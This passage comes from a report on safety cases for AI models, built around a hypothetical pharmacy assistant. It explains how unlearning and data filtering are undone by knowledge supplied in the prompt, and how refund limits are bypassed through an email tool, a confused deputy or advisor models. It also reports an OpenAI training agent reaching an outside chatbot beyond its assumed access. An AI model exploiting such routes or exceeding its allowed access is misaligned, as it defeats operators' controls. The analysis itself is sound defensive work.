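Training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Training a three-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, the number of tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, would therefore take about 10²² operations. At the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the computing would cost around $33,000. Training it on ten trillion tokens, which is closer to what the makers of good small models use, would cost about $600,000.

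A national chain could easily pay the smaller sum, but it would also need engineers who can build a filter and train a model, and it would probably have to pay for some failed attempts. The resulting assistant would be worse than one it could download for free. O'Brien and colleagues say their own models can't compete with other open models of similar size. The chain can't simply buy a filtered model either. Some leading developers mention filtering harmful material, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what it removed or how it checked. These filters also target subjects such as weapons, and no general supplier has much reason to remove medicine.

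That leaves the chain with an ordinary small model, which is likely to have some knowledge of doses but to be less accurate about them than a large one. The nearest evidence of how it would behave is the answers Rathi and Radford collected from their filtered models. These were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Some were obvious nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are bacteria. Others were fluent but false, such as a claim that dry lips "can indeed be a symptom of various conditions, including cancer". An unfiltered small model would presumably produce less nonsense and more mistakes that sound plausible, which customers are less likely to notice.

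Suppose the large model and the small one each gave a dose to 200 customers a year, and the large one was right 98 per cent of the time and the small one 70 per cent. The large model would give the wrong dose to four customers and the small one to 60. The small model would have to give doses less than a fifteenth as often as the large one to give fewer wrong doses.

The chain could reduce that number by training the small model to decline medical questions, and thorough filtering would have helped with this. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. They think a model can easily learn to separate a subject missing from its training data from the subjects included in it. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical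 ones. An off-the-shelf small model has been trained on plenty of medical text, so it would lack the token-filtered model's advantage in learning when to decline.

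## Counting what tools give back

Suppose the pharmacy chain did get a small model that had learned nothing about doses. An assistant that can't look anything up is of little use in a shop, so the chain would connect it to the stock database. The record for amoxicillin might read "500 mg capsules, pack of 21, take one three times a day", because somebody once copied the whole label into the description field. When a customer asks whether amoxicillin is in stock, the tool puts this record into the prompt, and the assistant can then state a dose that isn't in its weights.

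The reachable set R depends on the whole system, including its tools, so any tool can enlarge it. The stock database enlarges it by supplying knowledge, and a payment tool by supplying a means of action. Testers who have shown that a model is unable to do something without tools therefore have to test it again with its tools switched on.

### Knowledge that returns through the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how a prompt can supply knowledge that a model has lost or never had. They call this ununlearning. It depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to do a new task from a description in the prompt, without any change to its weights.

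The paper's example uses animals. A tiger is a cat that is also big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer doesn't want a model to reason about tigers and removes the concept. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still needs "cat". A user can write that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can then answer questions about tigers again. The developer could prevent this only by removing "big" and "striped" as well, which would impair the model's reasoning about zebras.

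Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning, and x a question on the forbidden subject. Ununlearning means that there is some added text c for which

M′(c + x) ≈ M(x),

so the altered model, given the right text, answers much as the original did.

Better unlearning doesn't solve the problem. Exact unlearning, the most any method can achieve, produces the model that the developer would have had by leaving the material out of training. A user can still explain tigers to that model, so the argument also applies to data filtering, however thorough the filter.

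Doses are easy to rebuild this way. A dosing instruction consists of a number, a word such as "tablet" and a time of day, and a shop assistant needs all of these to talk about pack sizes and deliveries. The assistant may even work out a dose that no record states. If an order shows 28 tablets and the next repeat is due in 14 days, the customer takes two a day. An engineer searching the database for doses might pass both fields as harmless. Shumailov and colleagues warn that it is hard to foresee what a model can infer by combining harmless facts.

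Their paper is a conceptual argument without experiments, and they accept that models can't do every task perfectly from a description alone. A few words can define a tiger, but a skill that takes people months to learn is much harder to put into a prompt. Ununlearning probably works best for restoring short facts, which is a problem for the pharmacy because a dose is a short fact.

Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who removes knowledge also needs to filter the model's inputs and outputs for as long as it is in use. They doubt that filters can be complete, since the same sentence may be harmless in one conversation and harmful in another, and a user can split a forbidden question into innocent parts. They consider training the model to treat a subject as off limits, but this requires somebody to foresee the harmful uses, much as an instruction does. A person looking for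 a dangerous recipe can also learn from a refusal that he has found one.

They leave open who is responsible when a user supplies a harmless fact and the model draws a harmful conclusion from it. The chain would face this question if a customer pasted in his medicine label and asked whether "three times a day" included the night. He would have supplied the dose himself, but the assistant would be interpreting it, which the chain has forbidden.

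### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models could use forbidden knowledge given to them in the prompt. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the documents they had used to build the filter, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from them. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without seeing the paper, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models took the test "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

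Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book test. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights, but they could still use facts in the text they were given. Filtered models with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen subject, were less likely to answer correctly even when that text contained the answer.

Filtering outlasted circuit breaking in the retraining tests, but in the open-book test circuit breaking held and filtering did not. This is probably because circuit breaking acts on the subject wherever the information comes from, whereas filtering affects only what the model learned in training. The open-book result counts against the general claim that inability is a more reliable basis than trained suppression.

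Combining the two methods protects against either retraining or an added passage, but not against both at once. Every defence failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then gave them the passage. The pharmacy might accidentally do something similar if an update to its assistant weakened the circuit breaking and the stock database then supplied the doses. Suppression may also have a drawback that the test didn't measure, since an assistant that processes medical text badly might struggle to read the stock records.

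The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the test had only multiple-choice questions. The open-book questions were also designed to be easy, so a good score shows only that a model can find an answer in a short text. That ability is enough to concern the pharmacy, because its assistant mostly finds answers in records and passes them on.

O'Brien and colleagues add a caveat that makes the result less alarming for weapons. If a model can find harmful information with a search tool, a person could use the same tool without the model, so the model probably gives them little extra help. A pharmacy customer can likewise read the leaflet in the box, but the chain's rule is meant to stop the assistant from telling a parent how an adult's label applies to a child, not to keep doses secret. The caveat also assumes that the user can open the same sources as the model. If the chain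 connected the assistant to its pharmacists' reference works or to patients' records, customers could get information through it that they couldn't otherwise get.

The weakness can also be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep knowledge with both good and bad uses in a separate database, and let its model consult it only for trusted users. The chain could then use the same model, which lacks this knowledge, for everybody, and connect it to the dosing reference only for logged-in staff.

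With such a model, the rule about doses would depend largely on what its tools return, which is easier to check than what a network has learned. Engineers could go through the fields of the stock record, delete the label text and hide the repeat dates. They could also test the model on 100 drugs with the tools off and then on. Suppose it gets 20 doses right by guessing without the database and 90 with it. After the engineers cut down the records, its score should fall back to about 20. If it falls only to 45, some field still reveals doses.

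None of this helps with an ordinary small model, which can already state some common doses. Changing the database also doesn't affect what customers paste into the chat.

### Permission and authority

Computer scientists have studied for decades how to limit what a program can do when it works alongside other programs, and tools that act, such as email, raise the same question. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish a program's permissions from its authority. Its permissions are the actions it may perform on the things it can access directly, while its authority covers all the effects it can cause, including through other programs.

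In their example, Alice may read a computer's password file and Bob may not. If Alice is allowed to send messages to Bob and sends him copies of the file, he has the authority to read it without the permission, and nobody has broken a rule. Bob's authority depends on both the permissions in the system and what Alice does with hers, so checking Bob's permissions alone would not reveal it.

*Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later defined both terms formally, with separate bounds for what a program can do now and what it may eventually be able to do. An AI system's list of connected tools gives its permissions, and the actions in its reachable set correspond to its authority. A safety case needs to be about those actions.

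Most programs have far more authority than they need. Miller and Shapiro give the example of Solitaire, which only has to draw in its window, respond to the player and perhaps save a game. On the widely used operating systems of their time, it ran with all of the user's authority, so it could have searched his email for secrets and sold them without breaking any of the system's rules.

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant has no payment tool but has an email tool for sending order confirmations and forwarding complaints. The tool accepts any address, including that of the accounts department, which can pay refunds. The assistant's options for the damaged order, with the same scores as before, are now as follows.

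| Option | Score | Harmful (in F)? | Open with neither tool? | Open with the email tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund through a payment tool | 9 | Yes | No | No |
| Refund requested from accounts by email | 8.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Store credit through a payment tool | 8.5 | Yes | No | No |
| Hand over to staff | 6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apology | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The refund by email scores slightly lower than a direct refund because the money takes a few days to arrive. It is still the best option available to the assistant, so removing the payment tool has only made refunds slower. The payment takes five steps, and each relies on a permission that somebody granted for a good reason.

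| Step | What happens | Permission it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer writes that his order arrived broken and that he wants his money back | Anyone may use the chat |
| 2 | The assistant writes an email to accounts with the order number and the amount | The assistant may send email |
| 3 | The mail server delivers it from the customer-service address | Customer service may write to accounts |
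| 4 | The accounts software recognises the address and opens a refund | Accounts may act on requests from customer service |
| 5 | The payment system pays the customer | Accounts may order payments |

Every check succeeds, and an engineer who inspected only the assistant's own tools would find nothing that moves money. The developers of the email tool and the accounts software may both have done their jobs properly. *Robust Composition* (2006), a Johns Hopkins University dissertation, deals with the general problem of separately written programs interfering with one another in unexpected ways when people combine them.

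Suppose instead that a clerk reads the emails and pays only some of the requests. Let q be the share he pays, and suppose a rejected request is worth no more to the assistant than an apology. The expected score of writing to accounts is then

8.8q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + 5.8q,

which is higher than the 6 for a handover whenever q is above about 0.52. The clerk could reject four requests in ten and the assistant would still do best by asking. He would have to reject nearly half before a handover became the better option. Even then an assistant that doesn't maximise anything might send the email because a customer told it to.

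### The confused deputy

In this chain, the accounts software has the authority to pay and uses it at the request of someone who lacks it. Hardy named this kind of mistake in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He describes the paper's story as nearly true, with inessential details changed.

The incident took place at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive extra output for finding errors. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it a licence to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for his output, and because the compiler had a licence for that directory, the operating system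 let it write over the bills.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some people may have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever Tymshare added another. The pharmacy has the same difficulty listing everything that counts as money.

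The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare granted the licence. To notice that it had become wrong, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The pharmacy's accounts software may likewise have been safe for years, while only people could send mail from the customer-service address, and become unsafe on the day the assistant got its email tool.

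Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rules for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

His preferred solution is to stop using names. The customer's request would hand the compiler a token that both identifies a particular file and permits writing to it, and the compiler would have a separate token for its statistics. A customer who has no token for the billing file can't pass one on. The compiler no longer has to judge whether a request is proper, since it can write the output only where the customer himself could have written it. (Hardy calls such a token a capability, a term from computer security that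 has nothing to do with what a model is able to do.)

The pharmacy assistant is a deputy of the same kind, because it works for both the chain and the customer. The email to accounts has the chain's address on it, but its contents come from a customer. An instruction never to request refunds would rely on the model's judgement to separate what comes from the chain from what comes from the customer, and language models receive both as text.

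### Whether anyone can calculate the limit

To rule out refunds, the chain has to cover everything the assistant can reach. An engineer can map this by starting with the assistant, adding everything it can call, then adding everything those things can call, and repeating until nothing new appears. In the example, the payment system appears in the third round, after email and accounts.

This procedure works when the map stays the same. But in many computer systems, programs can create other programs and grant them rights, so the map changes as the system runs. The engineer then needs to know whether some sequence of permitted steps could give a program a right it shouldn't have.

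Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that this question is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can answer it correctly for every possible system. Their proof shows that rules for granting rights can imitate any computer program, with the right leaking exactly when the program finishes. Alan Turing had already shown that no general procedure can determine whether a program will finish, so no general procedure can determine whether the right will leak.

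According to Miller and Shapiro, the theorem means that it is possible, and in their words "depressingly easy", to design rules for which the question has no general answer. People often take it to mean that nobody can calculate the limits of any system, but Miller and Shapiro count at least three protection systems for which researchers have proved that the question is decidable. The question is also decidable when nobody can create new programs or files, because there are then only finitely many ways to arrange the rights, and a computer could in principle check them all.

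A safety case can also use a conservative bound instead of an exact answer. The engineer can assume that every program passes on every right it can, and work out what the assistant would then reach. As Miller and Shapiro explain, this calculation gives either a reliable "no" or a "maybe". A "no" is enough for the safety case. If the result is "maybe", the engineer can try to tighten the bound by considering how some of the programs behave.

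For the pharmacy, the cautious calculation gives "maybe", because the assistant can reach the payment system through accounts. The answer becomes "no" if the accounts software pays only when a manager has signed a form in a separate program that the assistant can't reach. That answer depends on how the accounts software behaves, and an engineer can check this by reading its code line by line. Nobody can read a language model this way, so it is safest to assume that the model will do anything its tools permit and to rely only on the behaviour of ordinary programs. The chain would then get the same answer for the small build and the large one.

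Miller and Shapiro describe a class of systems in which programs can change the map only in limited ways. A program can affect another only by sending it a message, can send messages only to programs it already has access to, and can pass on only access it has. They summarise this as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no path joins the assistant to the payment system, neither of them can create one. Somebody outside the system can still connect them, for example with a careless software update.

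### Restoring a bound

The email tool is dangerous mainly because it can send any text to anyone. The chain could replace it with a complaint form that takes only an order number, which must belong to the logged-in customer, and a reason, which the assistant picks from a list of five. A customer with three recent orders can then cause at most 15 different messages, and an engineer can check what the accounts department does with each. By comparison, a vocabulary of 20,000 words allows about 10⁴³ ten-word messages, though most would be nonsense.

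The check is still necessary. If the accounts software automatically pays for every order reported as damaged, customers get money through the form just as they did through the email. A fixed format makes the messages few enough to examine, but their effects depend on the program that receives them.

The chain can also hand over access instead of names, as Hardy recommends. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two commands for copying a file. The first passes the names of two files to the copying program, which must therefore be able to open any file its user might name. With the second, the user's own command program opens the two files and passes access to them to the copying program, which needs no other access. Likewise, when a customer logs in, the website could give the assistant access to his orders alone. If he then typed in a stranger's order number, the assistant could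 not look it up, however persuasive he was.

Another measure is to prevent text written by outsiders from influencing which action the system takes. One part of the system could choose which tool to call, using only the customer's request and a list of permitted actions. A second part would read order notes, incoming emails and product reviews, and could return only values of a fixed kind, such as a date or an order number. A note that reads "refund customer" could then supply a wrong value but couldn't trigger a new action. This helps less against the customer, because his request starts the process. The protection against him is that the list contains no action that leads to a payment.

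Small programs between the model and the things it might misuse can enforce most of these limits. Miller and Shapiro report that in systems built on such principles, simple programs limited the rights of "arbitrarily complex, untrusted programs". That is encouraging for a chain that wants to use the large model, because the limit doesn't depend on the model being weak or obedient.

The measures make the assistant somewhat less useful, because a customer whose complaint fits none of the five reasons has to wait for a member of staff. They also don't stop the assistant from giving dosing advice, which it can do in the chat without using a tool.

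Some assumptions behind the bound may also fail. Miller and Shapiro analyse models of systems, not implementations, and they leave out hidden channels, through which programs influence each other in ways their designers did not intend. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot, although OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the agent had no live internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October after tightening security and barring internet access.

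A more capable system may also acquire means that nobody gave it. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, accept that one can sometimes argue for inability from how a system is built, without testing it. For example, GPT-2's design and training data show that it can't process sound. But they expect arguments from missing affordances to become harder as systems become more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could obtain the affordances without its deployer intending it. A shop assistant with a complaint form and a stock lookup has little chance of doing this, but a general agent with a web browser might find a service that sends gift cards.

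The chain can easily test its own boundary before it opens the website to the public. It can send accounts a hundred invented complaints through the assistant's form, including a few that ask for money in every way the form allows. If accounts pays even one of them without a manager's signature, the assistant has a way to give customers money.

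## Counting what other models give back

A small model can call a larger model as a tool. The pharmacy chain might connect its small model to a large general one for questions that the small one can't handle, such as a complaint about three orders that arrived in two parcels. The large model can give the assistant nearly any common dose, while a stock database can give it only the doses that somebody copied into it. The large model can also suggest plans that the small model would never have come up with.

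### How a small model gets help

In a handover, the small model passes the conversation to another model, which then answers the customer directly. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page of developer documentation, gives the example of a customer-support app with separate agents (models with their own instructions and tools) for order status, refunds and common questions. Each handover appears among the first model's tools, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent".

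A small model can instead get advice partway through a task and then continue. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) announced a tool for this in Claude models. The smaller model does the whole task and consults a larger advisor model when it reaches a decision it can't reasonably make. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, but it calls no tools and writes nothing the user sees. In Claude Code, a programming assistant, the user can choose the advisor, and the main model decides when to consult it.

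Models can also split a job into parts. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a main agent that stays responsible for the final answer and calls specialists as helpers, for example to summarise a text. Often a large model divides the work among smaller ones, but a small model can also send the hard parts to a large one.

Deployers build these arrangements to save money and time. Most steps in a job are routine, so a cheap, fast model can write most of the text. Anthropic, which sells the models described here, says an advisor's reply is typically only 400 to 700 tokens long. In the company's own tests on BrowseComp, which involves finding obscure information on the web, its small model Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7 per cent alone and 41.2 per cent with the larger Opus 4.6 as its advisor. The pair scored 29 per cent lower than the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but cost 85 per cent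 less per task.

Suppose a conversation costs the pharmacy chain 0.2 cents with the small model and 2 cents with the large one. A million conversations a year would cost $20,000 on the large model. If the small model started them all and handed one in twenty to the large model, they would cost $3,000.

### How much of the gap advice closes

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a weaker model gains from occasional advice. It paired Google's Gemini 3 Flash with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro as its advisor and allowed at most four consultations per task. A separate program decided whether to consult the advisor before each new step, when the work stalled, and just before the system delivered its result. The program considered only how far the task had got (four possible values), whether the latest output showed an error (three), and whether the advisor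 had already given advice (two). For each of the 24 resulting combinations, it learned whether advice was worth its price.

During training, each attempt at a task earned a score of

G = Y − κN,

where Y is 1 if the attempt solved the task and 0 if it failed, N is the number of consultations, and κ is a fixed charge for each one. The program therefore learned to consult only where advice raised the chance of success by more than it cost.

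The benchmarks covered fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified), various tasks done by typing commands (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and telecom customer service (τ²-bench). The table shows the share of tasks solved. The gap is the difference between the two models' scores when each works alone.

| Benchmark | Weaker model alone | With advice | Stronger model alone | Share of gap recovered | Cost relative to stronger model alone |
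|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 18.0% | 48.0% | 62.0% | 68.2% | 48.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.3% | 34.7% | 51.3% | 44.4% | 40.9% |
| τ²-bench | 72.5% | 93.3% | 98.3% | 80.6% | 34.5% |

Selective advice recovered 44 to 81 per cent of the gap at less than half the cost of using the stronger model alone. If a small model scores 20 per cent and its advisor scores 70, the gap is 50 points, and the pair would score between 20 + 0.44 × 50 = 42 per cent and 20 + 0.81 × 50 = 60.5 per cent. Someone who tested only the small model would report 20 per cent. Sowietzki and colleagues used one pair of models and only 40 or 50 test tasks per benchmark, so other pairs may fall outside this range.

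Timing accounts for much of the gain. On the software benchmark, a system that consulted almost as often but at random moments solved only 28 per cent of the tasks. When Sowietzki and colleagues let the language model coordinating the work decide when to consult, it did so about once every two tasks, mostly in the final third of the work. This closed 26 to 58 per cent of the gap, which in the example would put the pair at 33 to 49 per cent. Anthropic's tool also lets the weaker model decide.

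Building a safety case on those lower figures would be a mistake, because it is easy to make a system consult more. A system that consulted at every opportunity solved 20.7 percentage points more of the software tasks when its limit rose from four consultations to ten. Making the penalty for consulting five times as large in training cut success from 48 to 29.3 per cent. A setting that a manager might adjust to save money therefore also changes what the system can do. It is safer to assume that the pair can do whatever the advisor can do alone.

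Even that assumption may be too low. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) tested two related models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on 257 short programming tasks. The small model failed 97 tasks, and the large one solved 54 of these. But the small model also solved six tasks that the large one failed. A system that always used the right model for each task would therefore solve 214 tasks, or 83.3 per cent, compared with 80.9 per cent for the large model alone.

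Both models failed the other 43 tasks, which limits what a pair can gain. The large model failed 19.1 per cent of all the tasks, so if the two models' failures were unrelated, it would have failed only about 19 of the 97. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. An inability argument can therefore still work for a pair if the harm is too difficult for either model, but stating a common dose is not that difficult. Shaikh tested one pair of models once, on one benchmark, so the size of the overlap is uncertain.

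He also built a system that estimated the small model's chance of success while it was writing and handed the task over if the estimate fell too low. It handed over 37 per cent of the tasks, on average less than a third of the way through, and raised the success rate from 62.3 to 74.7 per cent. It tended to miss cases in which the small model was wrong but its output showed no sign of uncertainty. The same may be true when a small pharmacy model invents a plausible dose, and an advisor would then not prevent the error.

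*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) found that models are also bad at judging when to pass a decision to a person. The study tested eight models on decisions such as whether to approve a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66 per cent of the 304 combinations of model and test condition. Some tended to act even when they were right little more than half the time, while others tended to escalate when they were right nine times in ten. Neither a model's size nor its design predicted which it would do, so the chain would have to measure how often its own assistant passes difficult customers to staff.

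All these experiments used harmless tasks, and nobody had told the stronger models to withhold anything, so the results show how much ability a pair gains when the stronger model is free to help. With a forbidden request, the pair might recover almost none of the gap because the stronger model refuses, or nearly all of it because a detail such as a dose fits into one line of advice and the small model only has to copy it. The filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' open-book test similarly found answers in an abstract.

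### What the safety claim then rests on

Suppose that the chain's tests had shown, against expectation, that the small build knows no doses at all. Let s be the share of dosing questions on which it consults the advisor, a the share of those consultations in which the advisor supplies a dose, and u the share of those doses that the small model passes on. The assistant then gives a dose in a share of dosing conversations equal to

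s × a × u.

Suppose that s is 30 per cent, a is 1 per cent and u is 90 per cent. The assistant then gives a dose to 20,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 54 of the 20,000 customers who ask about doses each year, well over the chain's limit of ten. To meet that limit with the same s and u, the advisor would have to supply a dose in no more than about one consultation in 540. The advisor has the knowledge, so only its instructions and training can keep it from supplying doses more often. The small model's lack of knowledge therefore no longer supports the claim that the assistant can't give dosing advice.

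Models can ask for advice but seldom do so unprompted, so s might be close to zero unless someone adds a sentence prompting them to ask. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation recommends that developers add a short reminder, as a user message, when a small model hasn't yet consulted the advisor. In the company's tests, Haiku 4.5 then consulted it immediately in 98 per cent of attempts, and Sonnet models did so in 74 per cent. Customers' messages reach the model in the same form, so a customer who tells the assistant to check with its advisor may well succeed.

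The small model might also ignore what it receives, which would lower u. Sowietzki and colleagues found that ignored advice was the main cause of 58 per cent of the remaining failures on the software benchmark, but the rate of ignored advice stayed below 7 per cent on the customer-service benchmark. A single number is presumably also easier to use than a plan for repairing a program. Ignoring advice can do harm as well, for example if the small model ignores "send this customer to the pharmacist".

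The argument is weaker for skills that take many steps, because advice closed less than half the gap on Terminal-Bench. It also doesn't apply to refunds if the large model only gives advice. An advisor without tools can't issue one, and a sound boundary around the assistant's own tools already accounts for any plan the advisor might suggest. A handover is different because the receiving agent may have its own tools. If the chain's assistant can transfer a customer to a refund agent, the assistant has the authority to cause a refund, whatever its own permissions are.

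The safety of dosing advice therefore depends on whether the larger model follows its instructions and whether it receives enough information about the situation to apply them. The arrangements differ considerably in what information they give it.

With Anthropic's tool, the small model can't write the question to the advisor. It can only request advice, and Anthropic's software then sends the advisor the full transcript, including the deployer's system prompt. This prevents the small model from leaving out the fact that a customer is asking. But Anthropic writes the advisor's system prompt, and the advisor receives the deployer's prompt as quoted context. The chain's rule against dosing advice then describes the small model's job rather than instructing the advisor.

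Anthropic reports that advisors follow instructions addressed to them much more reliably than descriptions of what the other model should do. Of the placements it tested, a line in the user's message worked best, although that line asked for shorter advice and the advisor could still exceed the limit. The chain could add a line forbidding the advisor to state doses, but a customer could address the advisor in the same way and ask for them.

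A developer who passes a conversation from one agent to another chooses how much of it to include. By default, OpenAI's software gives the receiving agent the entire history, but a filter can remove parts of it. A chain that dropped older messages to save money might drop the one in which a mother said the tablets were for her child.

The large model may get the least context when a small model splits up the work. If it receives only the question "What is the usual daily amount of amoxicillin for someone who weighs 20 kg?", it has little reason to decline, because a pharmacist might ask the same thing. The customer then gets a dose even though the large model broke no instruction and the small one had no information about doses. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found more generally that people can misuse combinations of models even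 when each model is safe individually.

When the newest Opus model is the advisor, the chain also can't read the advice, because Anthropic returns it in an encrypted form that the small model can still use. An engineer investigating why the assistant gave a dose couldn't tell whether the advisor had supplied it. Using the older Opus 4.8 as the advisor avoids this, because its advice arrives as plain text.

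### When the provider replaces the advisor

A pair can become more capable even if the small model stays the same. In the earlier example, suppose that a new advisor scores 90 per cent instead of 70. If advice still closes 44 to 81 per cent of the gap, the pair's score rises from 42–60.5 per cent to 50.8–76.7 per cent. That share may fall, however, because the small model might make less use of more sophisticated advice.

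Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, observed such a rise in the reverse arrangement, where a small model advises a large one. They trained a small open model to advise GPT-4.1 mini on calculating people's taxes, and the pair got 76.8 per cent of the answers right. When they replaced GPT-4.1 mini with the stronger GPT-5.2, without changing the small model, the new pair got 85.6 per cent right, compared with 67.2 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. The tax test had only 25 cases, and on a translation test a similar replacement raised the pair's score only from 45.8 to 47.8.

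Providers replace their advisors often. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 as the advisor in the tests it published in April 2026. A later version of its documentation recommended Claude Fable 5.1 for the greatest gain in quality, and a more recent version recommends Fable 5.2. The sample code in both versions uses Claude Sonnet 5 to do the work.

A deployer using this tool names the advisor in a single line of code, so the advisor doesn't change automatically. But whoever edits that line will probably regard the edit as a routine improvement, and an inability argument about the small model would stay the same. The provider also writes the advisor's system prompt and could revise it without the deployer editing anything. A new advisor may be more or less careful about doses than the old one. OpenAI found that a newer model stayed within its scope less reliably than its predecessor. A test of the small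 model would not detect a new advisor or a revised system prompt.

### Narrowing the connection

Capping the number of consultations does little for the pharmacy, because a customer needs only one to get a dose. The chain has to restrict what the small model can ask, what it can get back, or what the advisor may say, or else leave out the large model.

Without a connection to the large model, whatever the chain has established about the small build remains true of the assistant, apart from what its other tools supply. But staff must then handle every conversation the small model passes on. If it passes on 3 per cent of a million conversations a year, and each takes four minutes, staff spend 2,000 hours on them, a little more than one full-time job. An advisor that resolved two thirds of them would save about 1,300 hours, and the wages for those hours would be far more than the cost of running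 the large model. But it may resolve fewer, because Anthropic describes its tool as a weaker fit for single questions and answers, where there is nothing to plan, and most questions about opening hours and stock are like this.

The chain could instead let the small model choose from a fixed list of questions, such as which delivery rule applies when two branches share an order. If the questions contain no free text, engineers can put all of them to the large model in advance and read the answers. They might as well store the approved answers, so the assistant no longer needs the large model while customers are using it. But nobody foresees the strangest complaints, which most need a large model. If the chain adds a space for the customer's own words, the small model can ask almost anything again.

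Restricting the answer leaves more room for unusual questions. The large model could read the whole conversation and return one of five labels, such as "late delivery" or "medical question", while a simple program rejected any other reply. A customer might trick the model into choosing the wrong label, but he couldn't get a dose from it. The chain would sort customers better but gain little else, since staff would still have to deal with the difficult complaint.

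The remaining choice is a restricted advisor. Anthropic's tool accepts only the company's own models as the model doing the work, so the chain would have to write its own connection for its small build. The advantage is that the chain could then put its rule in the advisor's system prompt, include the full conversation every time and give the advisor no tools. It could also instruct the small model not to repeat any dose it receives. If this lowered u from 90 to 20 per cent in the example, the number of customers given a dose would fall from 54 to 12. The true figure would probably be higher than 12, because a customer whose wording gets past one instruction is more likely than most to get past the other.

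An advisor that lacked the knowledge would be safer, but it would be as hard for the chain to buy as a filtered small model. An advisor instructed to withhold that knowledge will also refuse some harmless questions, such as whether two packs of the same drug differ in strength, and the chain would pay for both models and still have to send those customers to staff. The chain would have to test the advisor's obedience as thoroughly as if it had chosen the large build, and it would still have to test whether the small model gives doses on its own.

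## Choosing what to rely on and when to review it

The pharmacy chain doesn't have to choose one basis for the whole assistant. An argument that works for payments may fail for dosing advice, so the chain should decide about each separately. For any outcome it forbids, it can ask four questions:

1. Can we put the outcome out of the system's reach without losing the purpose of the product?
2. Can we test that it really is out of reach?
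3. What can the system call, and does any of it bring the outcome back within reach?
4. Who can change any of this, and would we find out?

If the answers are good, the chain can rely on inability. If any answer is bad, the chain should assume that the system can produce the outcome, instruct it not to, and measure how often it follows the instruction.

Inability is a good basis for claiming that an assistant won't make payments. An assistant that can't pay anyone is still useful, because staff can handle refunds, and engineers can trace and test what its tools reach. The weakness is that other people can change the arrangement. The accounts department could drop its rule requiring a manager's signature, and the supplier of the branch software could connect the payment tool to the website. If neither would think to tell the people responsible for the assistant, the claim is reliable only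 until the next change.

Inability is a poor basis for claiming that the model is safe on dosing advice. The shop could manage with a model that doesn't know doses, since pharmacists can answer those questions, but nobody sells the chain a suitable one. An ordinary small model would probably fail the test. Wybitul considers giving each class of user a separate model. He calls this robust, because the forbidden knowledge is physically absent. He also calls it impractical for a provider that might have to train and maintain dozens of versions, though the chain would need only two.

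The chain also has to know how a restriction would affect customers before it can say whether the product still serves its purpose. Wybitul estimates that requiring proof of identity or qualifications for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of a provider's queries. In the pharmacy's case, 20,000 of a million conversations involve a dose, so sending all of them to a pharmacist would affect 2 per cent, plus any that the assistant refers by mistake. Wybitul suggests measuring such effects with a partial rollout. The chain could try the restriction in one region for a month and count the customers who were referred when they only wanted to know whether a drug was in stock.

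### How the two bases fail

Suppose a customer tries to get money out of the assistant in 1,000 of the year's million conversations. One version of the assistant has the payment tool and an instruction not to use it, and the instruction fails in 1 per cent of these attempts, independently each time. Another version has no payment tool. The engineers believe it has no other way to pay out money, but there is a 5 per cent chance that they have missed one, such as emailing the accounts department. If they have, 30 per cent of the attempts succeed.

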